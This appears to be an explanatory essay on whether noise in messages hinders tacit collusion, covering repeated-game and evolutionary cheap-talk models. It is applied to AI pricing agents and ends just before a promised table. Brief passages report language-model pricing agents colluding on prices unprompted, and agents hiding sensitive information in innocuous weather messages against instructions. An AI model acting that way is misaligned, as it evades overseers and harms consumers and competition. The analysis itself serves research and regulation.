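# Do noisy or ambiguous messages limit tacit collusion among AI agents?

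## Tacit collusion, messages and noise

In tacit collusion, competitors sustain an outcome that suits them better than ordinary competition would, usually a high price, without explicitly agreeing to it. The standard setting is a market with a few sellers. Each could win customers today by cutting its price, but expects the others to respond by cutting theirs tomorrow, so the price stays high. De Bijl writes in *Misconceptions about tacit collusion*, a blog post for the Dutch competition authority, that economists see tacit collusion as an equilibrium that can emerge without agreement or communication when firms interact indefinitely often.

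Sellers without an agreement have to guess one another's intentions from prices, public announcements and whatever else they can observe. Judges have doubted that this works well. In the US Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), a case about cheap cigarettes, Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that such firms "must rely on uncertain and ambiguous signals", which are open to misinterpretation. In June 1985 the manufacturer Liggett had raised the list price of its generic cigarettes, and the other firms followed some months later. In December, however, Brown & Williamson announced its own increase and withdrew it when the others did not raise their prices. An outsider cannot tell whether the rivals misunderstood the announcement or understood it and preferred the lower price.

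Software now sets many prices, and some of it can also write messages. Those messages can be lost, garbled or ambiguous, and whether this hinders or helps coordination is disputed.

### Why repetition can keep prices high

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's full plan of action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game over many rounds, and each can base its next action on what happened in earlier rounds.

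The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of price competition in miniature. "Cooperate" stands for keeping the price high and "defect" for undercutting. The figures are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether the rival cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). If the game is played once, the only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both players to defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if they both cooperated.

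Repetition changes the sum because a defection now has a later cost. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Suppose both players follow grim trigger: cooperate until a defection is seen, then defect for ever. A player who goes on cooperating earns 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

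A player who defects today earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better choice when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. The threat to defect is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither player gains by deviating alone. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) has the same inequality, with profits in place of the numbers, for any number of firms with different discount factors. Whether collusion can be sustained there depends on the least patient firm, because its condition fails first.

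A patient pair can thus keep prices high, but the condition does not guarantee that they will. "Always defect" is also an equilibrium of the repeated game at every value of δ, and many other equilibria lie between these two. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that repeated-game theory identifies which outcomes players can sustain but does not predict which one they will reach.

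Whether a player should try to cooperate depends on what it believes about its rival. If δ = 3/4 and each player chooses between grim trigger and "always defect", grim trigger earns 12 in total against itself and 3 against a constant defector, while constant defection earns 8 against grim trigger and 4 against itself. A player should therefore try grim trigger if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above 1/5. This threshold rises to 1/2 at δ = 0.6 and approaches 1 as δ falls towards 1/2. Cooperation remains an equilibrium throughout this range, but trying it becomes riskier as δ falls. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, call doubt about what the rival will do strategic uncertainty, and in their laboratory games a measure of it predicted well when groups would manage to collude.

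A second game keeps the doubt about what the other player will do but removes the temptation to cheat. It is a coordination game, which has several stable outcomes and in which each player wants to match the other. Each player earns 2 if both play A, 1 if both play B, and 0 if they fail to match. "Both play B" is an equilibrium because a player who switches to A alone drops from 1 to 0. If p is the probability that the other plays A, then playing A earns 2p on average and playing B earns 1 − p, so A is the better choice only when p exceeds 1/3.

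Some of the theory about messages replaces the two calculating players with a large population whose members meet in random pairs, and strategies that earn more spread. The equilibrium concept used here is neutral stability, which requires that a strategy be a best reply to itself and do at least as well against every other best reply to it as that reply does against itself. A few newcomers with a different strategy may survive alongside the incumbents, but they cannot earn more and take over. In the coordination game without messages, "play B" is neutrally stable because the only best reply to B is B. A population that has settled on B, the worse outcome, therefore stays there, even though every member would gain if all moved together.

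### Where the law draws a line and the theory does not

Explicit collusion reaches the same kind of outcome through direct communication or agreement. According to Harrington, US antitrust law distinguishes three cases. Firms that exchange direct assurances about their conduct are colluding explicitly, which is illegal. If one petrol station raises its price and a neighbouring station follows, lawyers call this conscious parallelism, which is legal. Concerted action falls between these two cases. A firm publicly announces a pricing policy, its rivals never reply, and all of them then adopt the policy. The legality of this is unclear. Harrington counts both conscious parallelism and concerted action as tacit collusion.

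European law draws a similar boundary. The European Commission's guidelines on horizontal cooperation agreements define an agreement as a concurrence of wills to cooperate. A concerted practice falls short of that, but the firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition, and their conduct on the market follows from it. Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's Guidance on Information Exchange* notes that firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, but they may not coordinate through direct or indirect contact. The rule could hardly be stricter, since a seller can hardly avoid noticing its rival's price. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, points out that regulators can also use a market investigation to deal with coordinated conduct without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding.

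So the legality of a high price depends on how firms arrived at it. Repeated-game theory is mostly about whether the price can last, which doesn't depend on how they got there. The condition δ ≥ 1/2 is the same for sellers who met to fix prices and for sellers who have never spoken. Awaya and Krishna (2014) give the general reason in *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion*. When all players see every action, or all see the same noisy signal of the actions, communication leaves the set of equilibrium payoffs unchanged because everyone already has the relevant information. They also show that explicit collusion can be more profitable when each firm sees only its own sales. Game theory does have a concept of agreement, but, as *Oligopoly Theory and the Agreement Requirement* observes, it means a binding agreement, and price-fixing agreements are void under competition law.

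Harrington objects that equilibrium analysis assumes the players' strategies are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Firms that have never talked are unlikely to have this knowledge. In his model, firms share only the understanding that all will at least match a price increase and that a failure to match will bring back the old prices. They have no shared understanding of who should lead the increase or to what price. The price then settles below the highest one the same firms could sustain with full mutual understanding. Talk can therefore help a cartel even when prices are perfectly visible, if we don't assume that its members already understand each other.

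Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing, binds no one and does not directly affect payoffs. Awaya and Krishna use communication to separate explicit from tacit collusion, so they would count cheap talk about prices between two sellers' agents as explicit. A hint in a public announcement falls in Harrington's grey area. The amount of noise in a channel does not depend on whether a court would classify its use as tacit or explicit collusion.

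### Four things that go by the name of noise

Four different problems get called noise, and arguments about one often do not carry over to the others. A message from one seller's agent to another may change on the way, so that "A" arrives as "B" and the recipient, seeing nothing odd, believes "B" was meant. The message may fail to arrive. It may arrive exactly as written but have several possible meanings, as "let us be sensible this quarter" does. Or there may be no message, only a week of poor sales, and the agent cannot tell whether a rival gave a secret discount or demand was weak.

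*Noisy communication and the evolution of cooperation* (Bhaskar, 1998) uses "message error" to mean that the message received differs from the one sent and the sender does not know it. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives a common formal version. With probability ε, the recipient sees a message drawn at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the sender wrote. Otherwise, the recipient sees the true message. The recipient cannot tell which has happened, but knows ε and can allow for it. If ε is small, most messages received are still informative.

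Message loss doesn't produce false messages, but a recipient who gets nothing can't tell whether a message was sent, and a sender who gets no confirmation can't tell whether it arrived. Blume and colleagues cite Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that gets through only half the time. If no pigeon appears, it may have been lost or never sent.

Vague wording, such as "tall" or "good", is better treated here as separate from error. A sender can choose to be vague, perhaps because a precise message would be evidence in court, and the recipient can see that the wording is vague. Blume and colleagues list three ways a conversation between two people can fail: the speaker picks the wrong words, the listener mishears them, or the listener misunderstands what they mean. They treat vagueness as another source of error because it can cause the third.

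Economists call noise in observing actions imperfect monitoring. Players see their rivals' actions only through unreliable signals, and this noise does not involve messages. Monitoring is public if all players see the same signal and private if each sees a different one. In the model that Awaya and Krishna study, which goes back to George Stigler's 1964 work on secret price cuts, each firm sees its own sales but not its rival's prices or sales. Monitoring can be imperfect even where firms publish prices. In the cigarette case, coupons, stickers, giveaways and rebates to wholesalers pulled what smokers paid below the list price, so list prices were a poor guide to who was undercutting whom. The false-alarm rate, φ, is the probability that a round of cooperation is read as a defection. Under grim trigger, one false alarm ends cooperation for good.

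### What a message can do

What an error costs depends on what the message was for, and messages between competitors can do at least four jobs.

One use of messages is to choose an outcome. In the coordination game, a believable "A" raises the other player's estimate of p above 1/3, and both are better off. Vespa and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, people who could not talk kept up cooperation less than 1 per cent of the time. Free-form chat before play raised cooperation to 95 per cent at the start and 80 per cent over the course of play. When the discount factor was lower, so that cooperation was only barely an equilibrium, the effect of chat disappeared. Chat seems to have helped people pick a good equilibrium where one existed, but it could not replace the incentive to stay there.

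Messages can also create shared knowledge. If raising prices alone is risky, it may not be enough that both sellers know the plan to raise them on Monday. Each also wants to know that the other knows the plan, and that the other knows this in turn. A public announcement establishes all of this at once, but a private message that could have been lost does not, even if it arrives.

An agent can learn something when a rival chooses not to send a message. If the rival could have objected to a price increase and did not, its silence is a kind of answer. This inference becomes unreliable when messages can be lost, because the agent cannot distinguish silence from a lost objection.

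Firms can also use messages to find out what rivals did. Firms that see only their own sales can exchange sales figures and compare them. This helps only when monitoring is imperfect, because there is nothing to report if every price is visible. Awaya and Krishna mention another use of messages, which is to exchange private cost figures so that a cartel can divide up the market. This is closest to choosing an outcome, except that the firms need information before they can tell which outcome is best.

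### The agents and their channels

The two relevant kinds of AI agent are learning pricing algorithms and language-model agents. Learning pricing algorithms try out prices, record the profit and shift towards what has worked. The best-known type, Q-learning, estimates how much profit each price will bring in now and later. These programs exchange no messages, and their closest equivalent is the price itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan, act, observe the result and repeat. It gets its goal from a written prompt and can write to other agents, including those of other firms. Both kinds have reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, and the language-model agents did so without being instructed to collude, according to *Mitigating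 Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

The channels between AI agents are imperfect, and much depends on what data the operator gives each agent. Bichler and colleagues compare language-model agents that receive the raw record of past prices, including rivals' prices, with agents that receive only a periodic summary. In some of their markets, an agent does not see its rival's price at all. A high price meant as an invitation to collude is visible in a raw record but may be lost in a summary. The recipient may also be unable to interpret the prices it sees. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues set Q-learning agents against language-model agents and found that the Q-learning agents could not interpret the cooperative price patterns that the language-model agents tried to establish. Prices stayed near the competitive level.

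Written messages bring further problems. Reid and colleagues note that language models fabricate answers, lose track of a task over long contexts and react to small changes in the wording of a prompt. An agent that misreports an offer introduces something like message error, and one that forgets an offer before setting its price is in the same position as one that never received it. Sensitivity to wording makes responses to vague messages even less predictable. Agents may also have a reason to obscure what they write. The CMA cites experiments in which AI agents, told not to share sensitive information directly, learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. Such messages are meant to be clear to the recipient but unreadable to outsiders, and they may not achieve both.

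Justice Kennedy's remark treats uncertain signals as an obstacle to coordination. Whether that holds for AI agents may depend on the kind of noise and the job. Errors, lost messages, vague wording and poor observation could limit tacit collusion, have little effect on it, or in some cases make it easier.

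## How message errors can help a population coordinate

In the coordination game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, a population that has settled on B stays there as long as its members cannot communicate. Messages can help the population move to A, because a small group can then try A among themselves and keep playing B with everyone else. Most economists who studied this idea in the 1990s assumed that every message arrives as sent, and several found that the population could still stay stuck on B. Bhaskar (1998) found that occasional errors in the messages remove one of the main reasons for this.

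In these models, messages initially have no meaning. Two members of the population meet, each sends the other one signal from a fixed list (m, m' and so on), and then both choose A or B. A strategy is a message to send plus a rule for what to play after each message received. Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, explain that adding such messages can never destroy a Nash equilibrium, so messages alone don't settle which action the population plays. If everyone else ignores the messages and plays B, the remaining player can do no better than send a random message and play B too. If messages help, it is by changing which strategies can spread.

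### The secret handshake

Robson proposed the basic mechanism in 1990. *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Schlag, 1993) describes his model as one in which newcomers can recognise one another, while the rest of the population can identify them only by how they play. Newcomers can recognise one another by sending a message that the rest of the population doesn't use.

Suppose everyone sends m and plays B, whatever message arrives. The message m' is available but nobody sends it. A few newcomers then appear who send m', play A if they receive m', and play B if they receive m. When a newcomer meets an incumbent, both play B and each earns 1, which is what two incumbents earn with each other. When two newcomers meet, both see m', both play A, and each earns 2. If newcomers make up a share x of the population, a newcomer earns on average

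(1 − x)·1 + x·2 = 1 + x,

while an incumbent earns 1. The newcomers are ahead at any x above zero, so they spread even if they start as a tiny group. A tiny group of newcomers who simply played A would fail, because nearly all their meetings would be with B-players.

Always playing B is therefore no longer neutrally stable. A neutrally stable strategy must earn at least as much against any best reply to it as that reply earns against itself. The handshake strategy is a best reply because it earns 1 against incumbents, the most any strategy can. But it earns 2 against itself, while the incumbents' strategy earns only 1 against it. The population also won't switch back, because once everyone sends m' and plays A, all members earn 2, the highest payoff in the game, and no newcomer can do better.

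Schlag summarises Robson's result for games with two actions in which players earn something if they match and nothing if they don't. An evolutionarily stable strategy in these games must be efficient, which here means that everyone ends up playing A. Evolutionary stability is stricter than neutral stability because the incumbents' strategy must do strictly better against every other best reply than that reply does against itself. Wärneryd reached a similar conclusion in 1991 for populations with cheap talk in which nobody randomises.

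### Babbling and punishment

The handshake fails if no message is unused. Suppose the incumbents babble, sending each of n messages equally often and playing B whatever message they receive. A newcomer who uses m' as a handshake will then mistake an incumbent for a fellow newcomer in one out of n of their meetings, play A against B, and earn nothing. On average, newcomers do better than incumbents only if their share of the population exceeds 1/(n + 2), which is a quarter with two messages and a twelfth with ten. Babbling is therefore neutrally stable, since neutral stability requires only that no sufficiently small group can invade.

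Incumbents can also block the handshake while leaving m' unused, by punishing anyone who sends it. Suppose everyone sends m and plays B after receiving m, but would answer m' by playing A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Against an incumbent, a newcomer who sends m' earns 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 by playing A and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 by playing B. Either way, it earns less than the 1 it would earn by sending m and playing B. Two newcomers who meet still earn 2 each, but this almost never happens while newcomers are rare. They would need to be more than a fifth of the population before their meetings with each other offset the punishment.

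Playing A with probability 1/3 is the harshest punishment incumbents can choose. If they played A more often, a newcomer could earn more than 2/3 by playing A, and if they played it less often, by playing B. Game theorists call this the minmax strategy because it minimises the most that the other player can get. Wärneryd's populations could not use it because it requires randomising. If every incumbent responds to m' with the same action, a newcomer can match that action and earn at least 1. Individual players need not randomise, though. The punishment is just as harsh if a third of the population would respond to m' with A and the rest with B.

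Agents in such a population have no reason to punish in response to m', but they also have no reason to stop, because m' never arrives and so the response never affects their payoffs.

### Which inefficient outcomes survive without errors

Whether punishment can last depends on whether members can change replies that don't affect their payoffs. In Kim and Sobel's model they can, because a member may adopt any strategy that does at least as well as its current one. The population is finite and changes one member at a time. Suppose everyone plays B and sends the usual message. Members can then switch, one by one and without lowering their payoffs, to strategies that would answer an unused message with A. Once all of them have switched, a member who sends that message and plays A earns 2, and this strategy takes over.

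Drift also eliminates babbling, because members can switch one by one to the same message until no one uses the others. Kim and Sobel prove that the population reaches the efficient payoff and stays there if there are at least two messages and the game has common interests, meaning that one pair of payoffs is strictly better for both players than every other. Their proof involves no message errors, but it assumes that strategies keep being replaced forever, even when all of them earn the same, and it sets no limit on how long the drift may take.

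Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, take the opposite view of drift. They accept that a population could slowly lose the habit of punishing, but consider this unlikely in the medium run, so they use neutral stability, which ignores the possibility. In the 2/1/0 game, they find that the neutrally stable payoffs are 2 and the sequence 1, 1½, 1⅔, 1¾ and so on (2 − 1/n for whole numbers n), up to a limit set by the number of messages.

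The values between 1 and 2 come from "polite groups" of messages. In a group of two messages, m₁ and m₂, members send each equally often. Two members play A and earn 2 if their messages differ, and play B and earn 1 if they match, so they earn 1½ on average. With n messages in the group, two members send the same one with probability 1/n, so the average is 2 − 1/n. Incumbents punish messages from outside the group by playing B, so an outsider can earn at most 1. A newcomer who sends one of the group's messages can do no better than copy the incumbents.

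Neutral stability thus rules out most of the payoffs between 1 and 2, but not the worst one. Banerjee and Weibull compare it with stricter versions of Nash equilibrium, which require an equilibrium to survive small mistakes in the choice of strategy. With enough messages, these versions still allow payoffs arbitrarily close to any value between 1 and 2.

Schlag uses a version of evolutionary stability that applies to sets of strategies. A population may drift within an evolutionarily stable set, but natural selection brings it back if it is pushed slightly outside. He shows that a strategy that leaves some message unused can belong to such a set only if it is efficient, because the population can drift until its members would answer the unused message in the way that suits a newcomer best. The inefficient strategies that survive therefore use every message. If the game has only two actions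 and both players always get the same payoff, the payoffs of these strategies approach the efficient payoff as the number of messages grows. But Schlag also constructs a game with three actions in which a stable strategy's payoff stays a fixed distance below the efficient payoff however many messages there are.

### Bhaskar's argument

In Banerjee and Weibull's model, punishment survives under neutral stability. Bhaskar uses the same stability concept but allows message errors, and his model reaches efficiency. According to his abstract, noise makes it impossible for an inefficient strategy to punish unsent messages, so newcomers can use these messages to coordinate on an efficient outcome. (Two library catalogues print "push" where the sense requires "punish".) The reconstruction below applies this argument to the 2/1/0 game, and its calculations are not Bhaskar's.

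In the punishing population, everyone sends m, plays B after m, and answers m' with A a third of the time. If each m arrives as m' with probability ε, independently for the two players, a member who receives m' can't tell whether a newcomer sent it or an error produced it. While newcomers are very rare, the cause is nearly always an error. In that case the other member sent m and doesn't know that it arrived as m'. That member most likely received m, so it plays B.

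The punishing reply now has a cost. The other player will play A only if it too has received a false m', and then only a third of the time, so the probability of A is ε/3. Answering m' with A earns 2ε/3 on average, while answering with B earns 1 − ε/3, which is more at every ε below 1. A member who punishes therefore loses (1 − ε)/3 each time a false m' arrives, or

ε(1 − ε)/3

per meeting. If 3 per cent of messages arrive wrong, this is about 0.01, or one per cent of a normal payoff. That is very little, but without errors the loss was exactly zero, and punishment could last only because it was free. Members who answer m' with B now earn slightly more than those who punish, and they spread until nobody punishes.

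This leaves a population that plays B whatever message it receives, so newcomers can invade with a secret handshake. They send m' and play A only when they read the other player's message as m'. They earn about 1 against incumbents and about 2 against each other, so they take over. A newcomer who misreads an incumbent's m as m' plays A against B and earns nothing, but the expected loss from such errors disappears as ε goes to zero.

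Polite groups fail for a related reason. Suppose that members send m₁ and m₂ equally often and answer an unused third message, m₃, with B. With errors, a member who sent m₁ will occasionally receive m₃ from someone who actually sent m₁ or m₂, with equal probability. If the other member sent m₂, that member has seen two different messages and will play A. The probability of A is therefore about 1/2, and since A is the better reply whenever this probability exceeds 1/3, members will learn to answer m₃ with A. Anyone who sends m₃ and plays A then earns about 2 instead of 1½.

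If a polite group uses every message, there is no unused message for errors to protect. But according to Banerjee and Weibull, Bhaskar also lets players condition their strategies on their role in the game, such as first or second player, which their own model does not allow. Newcomers can then follow a rule that the first player always sends m₁ and the second always sends m₂. They earn the usual 1½ against incumbents but 2 against each other, because their messages always differ and so they always play A. Banerjee and Weibull regard Bhaskar's model as an interesting alternative but stand by their own results for the more standard setting, in which players have no roles and every message arrives as sent.

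Bhaskar's theorem is that any neutrally stable strategy is efficient. According to Vyrastekova's *Efficiency versus Risk Dominance in an Evolutionary Model with Cheap Talk* (2002), the game is finite and may be asymmetric, the two players always have distinct roles, and there are countably infinitely many messages (one for each whole number). The efficiency result applies to limits of equilibria as the error probability goes to zero. Vyrastekova describes these limits as Nash equilibria, but being a limit of Nash equilibria can't be enough to guarantee efficiency. If everyone ignores all messages and plays B, nobody gains by deviating at any error rate, so this too is a limit of Nash equilibria. The result must therefore also depend on the stability requirement.

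A very small amount of noise gives a different result from no noise, because punishment lowers the punisher's payoff only when errors occur. If ε were zero from the start, agents could punish without any loss, and Banerjee and Weibull's inefficient outcomes would return. The limit as ε goes to zero therefore has to be taken after errors are introduced.

Kim and Sobel's drift and Bhaskar's errors both end the punishment of unused messages. Under drift, the share of members who punish may rise and fall for a long time before enough of them stop, because none earns more by stopping. With errors, those who stop do earn more, so selection favors them. This may be why Bhaskar called a 1994 version of the paper *Noisy communication and the fast evolution of cooperation*. However, selection is weak when errors are rare, and in the example above its strength is proportional to ε.

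Bhaskar's abstract also reports that evolutionarily stable sets exist in a larger class of games than previously known, because noise restricts drift. Without errors, replies to unused messages can change freely, and a stable set has to contain every population that this drift can reach. If any of those populations can be invaded, no stable set exists. Schlag gives an example of a game in which one action is always best and also gives the efficient outcome. Without messages, the population settles on that action, but with cheap talk the game has no stable set. With errors, every reply occasionally has consequences, so selection removes bad replies before they can accumulate.

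### Anderlini's argument that talk needs noise

Luca Anderlini reached a similar view of noise in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* (1995), but he studied two players who meet once, with no population in which strategies could spread. His example is a coordination game with payoffs of 3 for the good match, 2 for the bad one and 0 otherwise. He argues that without noise, it is hard to see how talk could matter. If neither player randomises, each sends one particular message in equilibrium, and probability theory does not determine what a player should believe after receiving any other message. The player may believe that the sender will play the bad action, and then the bad equilibrium survives.

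In Anderlini's model, messages arrive as sent, and the noise is in the players' choice of strategy. With a small probability ε, a player uses a strategy drawn at random from some distribution. Recipients therefore sometimes get unexpected messages and can work out what they probably mean.

Anderlini then shows that this is not enough. If the random strategies that send unusual messages also tend to play the bad action, the recipient should respond to every message with the bad action. Talk selects the good outcome only if, for each player and each pattern of noise, some message makes it likely enough (in his example, a probability above 2/5) that its sender will play the good action. A player who sends such a message and plays the good action is almost sure to earn 3, so no equilibrium can give that player much less.

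To guarantee that such a message exists, Anderlini restricts both the strategies and the noise to what a computer program could calculate, and requires the noise to include a wide enough range of programs. The messages are the infinitely many whole numbers. Under these conditions, only the efficient payoff survives.

In both arguments, noise makes unexpected messages arrive, which gives players a reason to care how they respond to them. In Anderlini's argument, an unusual message has to be evidence that its sender will play the good action. In the 2/1/0 version of Bhaskar's argument, by contrast, a stray m' comes from an ordinary member who is about to play B, so the right response is B. Incumbents learn nothing about newcomers from m' and merely stop punishing, but this is enough for the newcomers, who can play A among themselves.

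Anderlini's first step also applies to errors in the channel. Whether noise favours good outcomes depends on which messages it produces and who sends them.

### Common interest, risk and the number of messages

These efficiency results are strongest when both players want the same outcome. When they don't, Kim and Sobel show that every efficient payoff in their model recurs infinitely often, including those that favour one player at the other's expense. They conclude that their process then gives little guidance about how people will play. Schlag (1994), in *When Does Evolution Lead to Efficiency in Communication Games?*, finds that if members of two separate populations meet and their interests differ, not even sets with minimal stability properties exist. But if only one player can speak and its preferred outcome is a strict equilibrium, one in which each player would lose by deviating,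 Kim and Sobel find that the population ends up there, so the efficient outcome is simply the one the speaker prefers.

Errors also do not stop babbling. Suppose again that members send n messages equally often and always play B. Errors scramble the messages, but these already carried no information. Any best reply to babbling must play B after every message, since any of them may arrive, so it earns 1, like everyone else. Babbling therefore remains neutrally stable in the 2/1/0 game with a finite number of messages.

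Vyrastekova's account of Bhaskar may include an infinite supply of messages to ensure that some are extremely rare, since nobody can send infinitely many messages equally often. If babbling incumbents send a particular message with probability r, newcomers who use it as a handshake need a share of the population above r/(1 + 2r) to do better than the incumbents. However small the group of newcomers, some message is therefore rare enough for them to succeed. Hurkens and Schlag (1999) consider a different remedy, commitment, in *Communication, Coordination, and Efficiency in Evolutionary One-Population Models*. They find that some ability to commit is necessary to guarantee efficiency when all players come from a single population and the efficient outcome requires them to choose the same action.

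The 2/1/0 game is also an easy one, because A is the safer action as well as the better one. A player who thinks the other equally likely to choose A or B should choose A, and game theorists then say that A is risk-dominant. Blume (1996), in *Communication, Risk and Efficiency in Games*, studies games where this fails. One of his examples is a stag hunt, a game in which the best outcome requires both players to take a risk:

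| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 9 | 0 |
| Play B | 8 | 7 |

Both players still do best at A, but A is the better choice only if the other plays it with probability above 7/8.

Earlier models left out this risk because they had members change strategy one at a time, so a member adopting a new strategy knew almost exactly how the others would respond. Blume lets many members change at once. In his example, one population talks and another only listens. There are two messages, and in every period each player either keeps its strategy or switches to a best reply to what the other population did last time. Suppose the talkers play A and the listeners have learned to answer with A, but half of them do so only after the first message and half only after the second. Whichever message a talker sends, it meets A half the time. In the stag hunt it then earns an average of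 4.5 by playing A and 7.5 by playing B, so it switches to B and coordination on A breaks down. In an easier game that pays 3 when both play A, 1 when both play B and 0 otherwise, the talker would average 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B, so it would keep playing A.

In Blume's model, when only one side talks, having more messages makes coordination harder because the listeners can disagree about more of them. When both sides talk and the messages have no prior meaning, his method makes no prediction. But if players have even a slight incentive to use particular messages for particular outcomes, and everyone prefers the same equilibrium, only that equilibrium survives, regardless of the risk or the number of messages.

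Vyrastekova finds that having more messages to choose from helps. In her model, all members of a single population send messages, imitate whoever earned most in the last period, and occasionally make mistakes. Some of them babble and always play the same action. Others send a fixed message and play A only if they receive the same message back. The babblers hurt this second group because they sometimes send the right message by accident, which happens less often when there are more messages. If A is the riskier action, the population ends up at B in the long run when there are few messages and at A when there are enough. Depending on the payoffs, some risky games need only two messages, while others need considerably more.

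The table gives an illustrative calculation, for strategies of this kind, of the share of the population that must use the handshake before its users earn more than incumbents who babble and play B.

| Number of messages | 2/1/0 game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 70% |
| 10 | 8% | 27% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |

Blume also discusses a difficulty with the stag hunt that Robert Aumann raised in 1990. A player who intends to play B earns 8 if the other plays A and 7 if the other plays B. A player therefore wants the other to play A whatever it plans to do itself, so its announcement that it will play A is not evidence that it will. In the 2/1/0 game, a player who intends to play B wants the other to play B too, so it has no reason to announce A.

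The same payoffs make punishment impossible. In the stag hunt, a newcomer who plays B earns at least 7 whatever the incumbents do, which is as much as incumbents earn with each other. Answering m' with A some of the time would only raise the newcomer's payoff. A secret handshake therefore works in this game if there is an unused message, even when every message arrives correctly. If the incumbents babble over all messages, the handshake fails for a small group with or without errors. Errors change whether it works in games like the 2/1/0 game, where incumbents can keep a newcomer's payoff below their own and have left some message unused.

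## Does the handshake argument carry over to collusion?

Results about coordination games do not apply directly to collusion, because nobody gains by cheating in a coordination game, whereas a seller that undercuts a rival's high price does gain, at least for a while. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) considers games with several evolutionarily stable strategies that have different payoffs. Newcomers displace one stable strategy by playing another with a higher payoff among themselves. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one stable strategy, defection, so newcomers can recognise each other but have no better stable outcome to move to.

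### Why the handshake does not last in a single round

Suppose everyone in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 sends m and defects, earning 1. Newcomers send m', cooperate with anyone who sends m' and defect against everyone else. They earn 1 against incumbents and 3 with each other. If they make up a share x of the population, they average 1 + 2x, which is more than the incumbents' 1, so they spread as they do in the coordination game.

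Once handshakers are common, copiers can exploit them by sending m' and defecting anyway. A copier earns 5 against a handshaker, where another handshaker would earn 3, and 1 against another copier, where a handshaker would earn 0. Copiers therefore do better than handshakers in any mixture of the two, so they take over, and everyone earns 1 again, though they all now send m'.

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) show that once every defector sends the old signal, it no longer identifies cooperators, but a new group can start cooperating with a different signal. Play then cycles between cooperation and defection. In this working paper, the population cooperates half the time on average as the probability of mutation goes to zero. In the 2001 journal version, which has the same title, they claim only that it cooperates a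 positive fraction of the time. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. The level of cooperation was highest when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and cheating added little. In some cases, however, a larger reward for cheating raised the level of cooperation.

So the handshake can still produce cooperation in the dilemma, but only temporarily. A competition authority would see periods of high prices that break down and start again.

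Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found that the cycle can stop if agents also know something about each other's past. In their model, strangers meet at random for a single round, and each sees a few of the other's actions against earlier partners. A small share of agents follow fixed strategies whatever the payoffs. Heller and Mohlin call a dilemma offensive if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, and defensive if the reverse holds. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the game is offensive.

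They then add a signal that slightly lowers the payoff of agents who send it and of agents who check for it. If signals were free and finite in number, incumbents could block the handshake by babbling. When everyone starts out defecting, cooperative handshakers take over in both kinds of game. In an offensive game, copiers then replace the handshakers, and plain defectors replace the copiers because they avoid the payoff loss from signaling, so no state is stable.

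In a defensive game, the second wave of mutants still sends the signal but no longer checks for it. Instead, these agents look at the partner's record, cooperating if it shows no defections and defecting if it shows two or more. A third wave also stops sending the signal. The handshake only starts cooperation, and the records alone then sustain it. Heller and Mohlin sketch these arguments rather than prove them in full.

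Records work better in defensive games because an agent that sees a bad record expects its partner to defect, which is when it gains most from defecting. In an offensive game, it gains most from defecting against partners with clean records. Whether a market resembles a defensive or an offensive game depends on demand. Suppose two sellers without costs can each charge 10 or 8, and all customers buy from the cheaper one, splitting equally if prices match. Per customer, a seller earns 5 if both charge 10, 4 if both charge 8, and 8 if it alone charges 8. A seller therefore gains 3 by undercutting a high price and 4 by matching a low one, since it would otherwise sell nothing, so this market is defensive. If the lower price also brought in many new customers, the market could be offensive.

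In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), Heller and Mohlin allow agents to deceive each other and find that a stable outcome must still be efficient, but an efficient outcome need not be stable. In *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014), Szolnoki and Perc study a case closer to noise, in which defectors can disguise themselves as cooperators at a cost to their payoff, and conditional cooperators see through the disguise only with some probability. Better detection does not always help cooperation in their model, and deceit may fare better when it is costly. They attribute both effects to cyclic dominance, in which each strategy displaces one rival and loses to another, so weakening one strategy may mainly help the strategy it was displacing.

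### Repetition turns the dilemma into a coordination game

Sellers in a market usually meet the same rivals again. Suppose each pair plays the dilemma repeatedly, and each player chooses either grim trigger or "always defect". The table gives the row player's average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted by δ.

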